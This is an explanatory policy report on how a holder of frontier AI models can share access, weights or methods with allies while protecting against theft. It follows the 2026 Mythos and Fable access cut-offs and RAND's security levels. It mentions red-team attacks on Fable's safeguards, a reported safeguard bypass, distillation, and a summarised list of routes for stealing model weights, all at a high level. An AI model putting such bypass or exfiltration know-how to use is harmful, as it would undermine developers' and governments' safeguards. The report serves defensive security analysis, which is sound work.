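# Sharing frontier AI secrets with allies while protecting model weights

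## What are the secrets, and in what ways can they be shared?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or beats the most capable models of its day. A few American companies build the strongest ones, and governments now treat access to them as a matter of national security. American allies want to use these models and to check for themselves how dangerous they are. Rival states want them too, and each ally that gets access is another target for their intelligence services.

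Japan ran into this trade-off in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Attackers could use that skill too, so Anthropic at first gave access to only about 50 companies and organisations. The Japanese government asked for access to prepare its financial industry for attacks. It was among about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries that received access on 2 June, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its consumer version, Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic believed the government gave the order because officials had learned of a way to bypass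 Fable's safeguards. Citing one unnamed source, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government also acted because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

Japan had asked to use a model, while Britain asks to inspect models through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them before release. The Trump administration asked American developers to stop giving the institute unreleased models. It had reversed that decision by October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). An ally could also ask to hold a model, meaning to keep a copy on its own computers. How much each kind of access would expose depends on what a model physically is.

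### How a model is trained and run

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers start with roughly random weights, feed in a passage of text and have the model predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program measures the error, calculates how to change each weight to reduce it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

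Running a trained model does not change its weights. Given a question, the computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Query access is permission to use the model remotely, by sending it questions or tasks over a network and receiving the outputs. The weights stay with the holder, the firm or state that has them and decides who else gets access.

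Training a model costs far more than running it. According to RAND (2024), training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of processor-years and reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. By 2025, two years after GPT-4's release, the cost of a frontier training run was approaching $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

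All this money buys a file of model weights, measured in terabytes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying it would be trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. A terabyte takes under a quarter of an hour to copy over a ten-gigabit connection, which is ordinary inside a data centre. To run the model, a thief then needs computers, though far fewer than training took, and the model's architecture, which is the layout of calculations the weights fit into. RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. The thief never has to repeat the training, and the original holder can't monitor what anyone does with the stolen copy.

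### Four kinds of secret

Weights are the most concentrated secret, since they embody the computing power, data and methods used to train them. They are also the easiest secret to restrict access to, because they are stored in a known place and most staff at an AI company can do their jobs without reading the full file.

Algorithmic insights are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines them as new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better or more efficient. Some concern training itself, such as a better architecture or a way to clean data at scale. Others are applied after the main training, such as using human ratings to teach a model which answers people prefer. Still others make a finished model run faster or reason better. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for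 a given level of performance about every eight months.

Someone who steals a weight file has a working model immediately, while someone who steals an insight can use it to build each new generation of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that if a rival had learned the human-ratings technique before its inventors published it, the rival would have gained no model to run but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. It would still have needed chips, data and engineers. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government stole this kind of secret without taking any weights, by getting into OpenAI's internal communications and obtaining information about how its researchers design models.

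Research findings are another kind of secret, such as what a model can do, where its safeguards fail, and what it has discovered. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are restricting access to the research, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, and will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Someone who learned the details of such a flaw would not need the model that found it to exploit it. Anthropic does publish some findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses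 with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher, neither of which affected any system in use at the time.

Code and data accompany all of these secrets: the programs that run training, the tools for testing, and the collections of text and examples. Companies often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so RAND considers it less fully under the companies' control than weights. Code overlaps with insights because the same training recipe may exist as a program, as an internal document, and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief can target whichever version is least protected.

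### Attack surface, insiders and the lead

The attack surface is all the places, systems and people through which someone could take a secret. Mythos's was large from the start. Members of a private online chat group reportedly gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that other hackers had taken from a training-data firm. They could use the model but did not get a copy of it. David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because he estimated that giving about 40 companies access meant giving it to thousands of people.

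An insider is someone with authorised access who leaks secrets, steals them or lets a foreign service recruit them. For example, US prosecutors charged a software engineer who had worked at Google with taking its AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China, in a case that began in 2024 (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A state attacker can combine insiders with hacking and supply-chain tampering, which is why RAND puts such attackers at the top of its five-level scale of protection, SL1 to SL5.

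How much a theft matters depends on the lead, which is the time a rival would need to match the coalition's best model without stealing anything. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood put China's frontier AI about seven months behind America's. He also argued that Chinese firms owe part of their progress to stolen American technology. If he is right, the lead without theft was longer than seven months, though nobody can observe it directly.

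### The steps of sharing

The least a model's holder can share with a partner, meaning an allied government or firm, is test results, which show what the model can do and where it is dangerous. The partner can use them to patch its software or warn its banks without access to the model. A spy in the partner's files could take only the findings, though if the model has broken a cipher, those may be enough to do harm.

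Query access lets the partner use the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was to get this access to Mythos 5 under an agreement of early June 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. A spy can then steal an account and use the model, or steal the answers the partner has saved. Outsiders can also train their own model on a large number of answers, a technique called distillation. US agencies accused Chinese developers of using it, as Defense One (2026) reported in September. Query access also exposes the partner's questions, which the developer may keep and which can reveal a lot about a defence ministry's worries. Anthropic, for example, introduced 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

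Evaluators need deeper access than customers. They may want a model before its release, a version with the safeguards off, or readings of its internal calculations. Britain's institute was among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Such testing lets the partner judge the model for itself instead of relying on the holder's word. A thief with this access could use an unreleased, less guarded model and read the testers' notes on how to break it. Partners cannot always tell what the rules allow. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the unpublished US framework for new models bars sharing them with foreign governments.

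Hosted weights run on computers in the partner's territory, but the holder still controls the weights. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the machines are within the partner's jurisdiction. However, the weights are now at a second site, with its own building, staff and equipment suppliers that an attacker could target.

A partner with its own copy of the weights can run the model without asking, adapt it by further training, and keep using it if the holder changes its mind. Companies have shared weights this way. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI stated in October 2023 that Microsoft was the only outsider to which it distributed the weights of its proprietary models, and that everyone else got query access. Once two organisations hold the weights, an attacker can target whichever guards them less well. The partner,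 or a thief, may also learn some of the holder's methods by studying the copy.

Sharing training methods lets a partner build its own models if it has the computing power and the people. It also gives thieves more to target than the file of model weights, because the methods are in the partner's documents and code and in what its engineers know. Some insights are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation.

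In joint development, the partner's researchers work inside the project. They gain undocumented knowledge, such as which ideas have already failed, and their government gets a say in what to build next. More people also gain access to unfinished weights, methods, findings and code, and a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit any of them.

Each step gives the partner more than the one before, but is not necessarily more dangerous. For example, one test result about a flaw in widely used encryption could do more harm than a year of ordinary queries.

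### What the holder can take back

Query access is easy to withdraw. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it was cutting off both models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). British hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost Fable 5, according to a member of Parliament cited by Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The holder can also restore access selectively. In late June, Washington allowed Mythos 5 to return, first for a small group of American organisations, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

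A partner keeps the answers it has saved even after the holder closes its account. Once the partner has copied a file or learned a method, the holder can only refuse to share more.

| Step | What the holder can withdraw | What it cannot recall |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Future reports | Anything already told |
| Query access | The account | Saved answers, and models trained on them |
| Deeper access for evaluators | The account and early versions | Knowledge of abilities and weak points |
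| Hosted weights | The service, while its controls hold | The file, if someone has broken the controls and copied it |
| Partner's own copy | Updates and technical help | A working model |
| Training methods | Later methods | What the partner's staff have learned |
| Joint development | The partner's place in the project | Methods learned, and any weights or code taken home |

A treaty could oblige a partner to delete its copy of a model, but the holder would have no sure way to confirm that no other copy existed. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time by 2024, citing reports about models from Meta and the French firm Mistral. A stolen model keeps working but falls behind as the holder trains better ones. Methods vary more in how long they stay useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some to give an advantage for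 only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon something better replaces them or someone else finds them independently.

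## Why share with allies, and what does refusing cost?

The United States has a reason to share secrets with allies because it relies on other countries to make frontier AI, and the ones it might refuse supply things it would struggle to replace. Security alone would favor sharing nothing, since the United States can never be sure of taking back what a partner has copied or learned.

### What allies supply

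The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's AI processors, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory those processors need. Allies supply electricity and money too. Canada and Norway have plentiful hydropower for data centres, and the Japanese group SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

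Allies also supply people. The Council on Foreign Relations points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the staff who created and maintain the Mythos models include foreign nationals. Google DeepMind belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London.

Allied governments contribute intelligence and testing. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications with the United States for decades, which gives American agencies more chances to notice an operation against an AI company. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch by attacking them. Outside testers are useful because they can find flaws that developers miss. For example, researchers at Amazon found the way around Fable's safeguards that came to the government's attention in June.

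Allies also help preserve the lead. American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China would achieve much less if the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies sell similar equipment, did not apply limits of their own.

An ally could not easily use any of this to threaten the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, most of these countries rely on American forces or weapons for their defence, and a chip embargo against the United States would badly hurt the country that imposed it. A neglected ally is more likely to help a little less. It might enforce export controls loosely or steer public contracts towards someone else's models.

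### What allies want

Allies' most urgent need is defence. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first, so a bank without one may first learn of a flaw when it is attacked. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* that in mid-June 2026 no European bank had access to Mythos, and the EU was still seeking access to study the model's implications for it. The holder also gains from helping, because banks and hospitals on both sides of the Atlantic run much of the same commercial software. When a French bank finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, American customers get the fix too.

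Allies also want assurance that a state with much stronger AI than theirs won't use it to undercut their companies, read their communications or dictate terms in trade talks. Close ties between Washington and the AI companies make this worry worse. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that Trump and other officials have favoured taking government stakes in AI companies, following the government's purchase of 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The right to inspect models, a say over common rules, or a binding promise of notice before any cut-off might reassure allies.

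### When a partner stays

A partner can stay with the holder, build its own models or turn to another supplier. It stays if access plus assurance is worth more to it than the better of the other two options. Access that might vanish is worth less, so a careful partner would make this comparison:

p × A − (1 − p) × L + S > the larger of B and O

A is the value of access while it lasts, p is the chance that it lasts, and L is the loss if it suddenly stops. S is the value of the holder's assurances. B is what the partner would gain by building alone, after costs, and O is what it would gain from another supplier.

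Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 100 to a partner and being suddenly cut off is worth −100. The partner could instead use another supplier's weaker model, worth 60, or build alone, worth 30. If the holder offers no assurances and the partner sees a 95% chance of keeping its access, staying has an expected value of 90, so it stays. At 75%, the expected value is only 50, and the partner does better with the weaker model. The break-even point is 80%. If the holder instead guaranteed access to an older model worth 70, the partner would stay, even though it would be getting less than full access.

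A government can keep its accounts with American AI companies while paying for a national model. Computers, staff and training take years to put in place, so a government that fears losing access has to start building before that happens. A scare about access can therefore redirect spending long before anyone cancels a contract.

### The case for refusing

A country with a large lead can argue that its allies have no better alternative. Few of them could afford training runs that approach $1 billion each, and most defence ministries would hesitate to rely on a Chinese model. If allies will stay anyway, sharing earns little loyalty and adds ways to lose the lead. An ally's annoyance may also pass within months, but the theft of a model can't be undone. Congress took a similar view of the atomic bomb in 1946, when it barred the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain.

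Sharing is worthwhile for the holder if the help it gets from allies is worth more than the added chance of theft multiplied by the value of its lead. The longer the lead, the stronger the case for refusing, because theft would do more damage and a refused ally would find it harder to get something nearly as good elsewhere.

By that reasoning, the case for refusing weakened during 2026. In April, Mahmood put Chinese frontier AI about seven months behind. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and beat the American models on at least one independent benchmark, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if America slowed itself down. The real American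 lead may have been longer, because comparisons between released models leave out what American companies had yet to release.

The case for refusing also depends on the holder being able to protect what it keeps. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher (2026) relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. If he is right, a state attacker does not need to go through an ally, so shutting allies out would close some routes to the models but leave the companies themselves vulnerable.

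### Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to release to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It gave access to some organisations, including Apple and Nvidia, through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had comparable tools (Engadget, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). OpenAI had a similar programme for its own cybersecurity model. At this point the companies decided who got access. Allies without it at least knew why, and they could apply. The list could also grow, as it did on 2 June when 150 organisations, including the Japanese government, gained access.

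On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave Washington a larger part in these choices. It told several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not mention allies, and it rules out using the section on this framework to create a mandatory licence.

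Other governments inspect models too. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and have independent experts evaluate them. RUSI objects to the American arrangement because nobody outside can see the threshold, whereas the EU has published the legal basis for its powers. A detailed list of the cyber abilities that worry the NSA would help a rival, which is a reason for some of that secrecy. That reason does not apply to the list of partners or the order in which they get access, which allies most need to know.

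### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch both off. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented. American customers lost access only as a side effect. The government meant to exclude foreigners, and it made no exception for allies.

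Anthropic said the letter did not give details of the security concern. That left allies to choose between competing explanations. Anthropic pointed to the bypass Amazon's researchers had found, while Albergotti's source spoke of suspected access by a China-linked group. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that some blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, while others saw a continuation of its quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models. A partner would need to respond differently to each explanation. For example, tighter security might address a Chinese break-in, but a foreign bank could not settle a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

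The law offered little guidance. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that these rules are an awkward fit for access to a model. The government might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the entry that would have covered weights belonged to a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. Critics abroad had objected to that rule because it sorted countries into tiers, but a government could at least look up which tier it was in. By contrast, law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare, called the June order a "standardless export letter".

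Anthropic later argued that the order had protected very little. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not explained any other reason for the order. If the bypass was the whole reason, the government cut off its allies over something an attacker could already do with other tools.

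### The G7 and the return of access

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met in Évian, France, a few days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about an exemption that would have let a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted models. The diplomats who spoke to Rose and colleagues said the partners could be either countries or companies. If they were companies, an ally's government would depend on whichever of its banks or telecoms firms Washington approved.

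At a closed lunch with Trump and other leaders on 17 June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing. According to the headline of *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), Canada said yes to the coalition, but no binding commitments followed. According to RUSI, European leaders' talks with Trump and the company heads never took up the directive. The allies had asked for an exemption at dinner, but they left with neither an exemption nor a coalition.

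Talks between Anthropic and the US government restored access. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted entities, though it did not want this to become the long-term default. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

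After the controls were lifted, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. It promised to keep working with the government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad, but gave no date. Allied governments were therefore preparing for a NATO summit in Ankara the following week without knowing when they would regain a tool that some had only just received.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

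In July the White House set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to work with private companies to find and fix software flaws. A person familiar with it told CNBC that the White House would use it to decide which companies could have new models. Another person expected future releases to need explicit approval for each partner. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that companies alone decided when and to whom they released models. But in June the government had blocked two models and asked OpenAI to restrict a third, so a company choosing partners could hardly ignore the government's wishes.

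By 4 August officials had completed the framework that the executive order called for. They briefed selected companies but decided not to publish it, so allies had to guess how it would work, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Under leaked terms reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials would store models in high-security environments during the 30-day review, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs. A government could apply the same sensible precautions to an ally's testers. It remained unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described confusion among American companies too, since nobody outside the administration seemed to know how the programme worked.

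The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner. The executive order therefore established that Washington could get access first, but not who would get it next or how long they would wait.

### Britain's institute loses access, then regains it

In September, Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The decision caused concern within the government of Britain, a close ally, according to a Financial Times story that Ticong (2026) summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

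Politico explained why on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had helped to test Fable 5 in the weeks before its June launch. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the administration had previously applied it without excluding Britain.

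Seeing a new model first helps a government defend itself. If the model can find thousands of flaws, that government can start repairs while fewer people know how to find them. Asking a trusted tester to wait is harder to justify. Britain's institute wanted to examine the model, and its findings could have helped American officials decide what to repair. Delay also weakens the assurance an ally gets from testing, because a British minister has to rely on Washington's judgment that the model is safe.

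On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. According to Butcher, the story credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Straits Times noted that the White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report. The institute has its access back, then, because the administration privately changed its mind. No published rule protects that access, and the developers cooperate voluntarily. A country with less influence in Washington might not get the same result.

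### What allies did about it

Allies responded by asking for access, announcing their own models and taking more interest in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The requests brought the quickest results. Japan and other countries gained access to Mythos by applying, and Britain recovered its testing rights by lobbying. The EU kept asking, and the G7 delegations asked for an exemption. Technology and security executives from inside and outside the United States signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the June controls and adopt an open, scientific process for judging risks. Partners behave this way when they still think the American models are worth having, which supports the argument that a holder with a lead can annoy its allies without losing them, at least for a few months.

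Announcements of independent models also drew attention. The European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package that, according to RUSI, includes support for AI tools developed in Europe and a proposed law to expand the computing infrastructure behind frontier models. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

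Neither announcement provides a capability yet. The proposed law has to pass before it can fund a data centre, and a plan to design a model is several steps away from a trained one. The developer would still have to buy chips, hire people who can run very large training projects and keep funding new versions, because a model that matches the frontier at launch soon falls behind. Most suitable chips come from American designers, so Washington could restrict those as well, and a country with full ownership of its national model could still depend on the United States to train the next one.

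Some of this began before the June order. The Commission could not have drafted a large package of laws and strategies in the few days after 12 June. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, before Mythos was public. Southeast Asia, India and the Gulf states also have their own model projects. The order gave people who already wanted independence a vivid example to use when arguing for funding. RUSI makes the more careful claim that the cut-off fuelled a push for sovereignty, and doubts that the push will lead to genuine independence.

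Governments can already download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off. A partner may therefore value a somewhat weaker open-weight model more than a stronger one that could be withdrawn. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba and the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek, another Chinese model, to customers in Africa and Latin America.

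Open-weight models give users only partial independence. Users keep the version they have but rely on the developer to release the next one. A Chinese company could stop publishing its weights, either by choice or on its government's orders. Users would also have trouble proving that a downloaded model contained no hidden behaviour. These risks may be tolerable for translation or office work, but a defence ministry would probably find them less acceptable. Open-weight models therefore compete more strongly for everyday work in allied economies than for the most sensitive work.

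Even so, losing ordinary business would hurt the administration's strategy. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 aimed to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world, and officials had set up a programme to promote exports. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the June order badly damaged that plan. The two policies conflicted because officials, through the export programme, asked foreign customers to build on American models a few days before the government showed that it could take them away, and asked again a few weeks later.

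### Refusal or unpredictability?

Refusing access and suddenly withdrawing it do different kinds of harm, and events in 2026 allow a rough comparison. From April to early June, Anthropic refused access to most of the world. The reason was public, and foreign governments mostly responded by asking to join. After 12 June the response was angrier, and European politicians and companies talked much more about independence. Partners had lost access they were already using, on a few hours' notice, for a reason nobody would confirm.

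The comparison is imperfect, partly because a company made the April decision and a government made the June one. In April only a few organisations had ever used Mythos, whereas Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, which meant that far more users had something to lose. Even a well-explained order to withdraw Fable would have caused trouble, because British hospitals that had started to rely on it would still have needed a replacement.

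Britain's experience in September is a better test, because the refusal itself was modest. Britain's institute lost access without a public explanation, the White House's request came to light only through a press report, and access returned after private lobbying. Restoring access repaired the immediate damage, but other allies learned that their own access depends on private contacts. If Washington had instead published a rule giving itself 30 days with each new model and the institute access on day 31, Britain would have disliked being second, but the institute could have planned its work around the date.

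Refusing allies access does harm even when the timetable is clear and predictable. A bank without access to a model that finds flaws remains exposed. Some allies may see even a reliable promise of second place as a reason to build their own models, especially if they fear domination more than interruption. A government may also sometimes have to act immediately on secret intelligence. If officials had learned that a Chinese group was using Mythos, they could not have waited for a notice period to expire.

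Unpredictability seems to have harmed trust more than refusal did, but refusal did more harm to allies' defences. The evidence about trust comes mostly from commentators and from announcements that had other causes as well. There are no public figures for contracts that moved from American models to others because of the June order, and no ally is known to have left. Any such losses will appear over years, as governments decide whose models to build into their tax offices, hospitals and armed forces.

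A holder of frontier AI secrets could reduce the downsides of refusing allies without sharing anything more. It could name the governments that qualify, state how long they must wait, promise notice except in emergencies, and explain any emergency afterwards. RUSI similarly asks for published criteria for what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do, with access limited to a set time and purpose. The holder could still keep its threshold for a dangerous model secret.

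Companies cannot offer this assurance alone. After Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, Microsoft promised its European customers to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise has some value, but a lawsuit takes months. Anthropic complied with the June order the same day, although it disagreed with the order and called it a misunderstanding.

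## What does it take to keep weights from a state attacker?

A holder has to protect its weights at home, whatever it shares with allies. In late 2026 the leading American companies can probably keep out criminals, but probably not a foreign intelligence service that makes stealing their weights a priority. They would need new buildings, new chips and stricter working habits to do better, and experts disagree about whether even those would stop the most capable states.

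### Who attacks, and how

Most people who work on this problem use terms that RAND introduced in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, mainly from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by the "operational capacity" behind them. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. OC3 groups crime syndicates with industrial spies and disgruntled employees because defending against any of them takes a similar investment. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 of them a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The same intelligence service can be an OC4 attacker to one company and an OC5 attacker to another, depending on how much it wants what each company has.

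An organisation capable of OC5 operations has upwards of 1,000 staff and can keep up a campaign for years, according to AI Frontiers.

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine families. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing logins, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth exploits features of AI itself, such as the possibility of distillation. The other four are eavesdropping (including on the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off), physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or blackmailing people.

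The experts then judged how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has only prepared for criminals may never have considered them. The judgments are least certain for the most capable attackers. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but they disagreed about states' access to large stocks of undiscovered software flaws and their ability to read signals leaking from equipment. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the publicly known cases understate the threat.

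RAND defined a security level to match each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most moderate efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on guarded servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
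| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, software for using the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, very strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

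A strong defence against one type of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. A company could build an isolated network and still have its model stolen because an engineer left a copy on an ordinary server. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

### How secure are the leading companies?

AI companies do not usually announce their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought the most advanced might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which brings together AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and security specialists.

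In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the results placed both companies at or just below SL3, as *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* relayed (Zougkalas, 2026). A company at that level can keep out crime syndicates but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

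An account of unpublished reviews from two unnamed people is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Thiergart's estimate and Geoffrey Irving's view that the companies could not stop a state from stealing their models. If both estimates are about right, the leading companies took a year and a half to move from the end of SL2 to roughly SL3, and the remaining two levels are much harder to reach.

The companies' own plans have not promised much more. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 was meant to stop most attackers, but not states that target the company specifically. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, reports in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind's 2025 commitments planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI's that year included no concrete security measure, even for models that made biological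 or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. They would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that invests heavily loses ground to competitors that don't.

### Why SL5 takes years

The SL5 Task Force wants American companies to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding they need it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. That would leave their most valuable models under weaker protection.

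The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers only the preparations that take longest. Companies would need to start work now to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. The standard's 43 controls, in 10 families, add to a general catalogue of security controls that the US government publishes.

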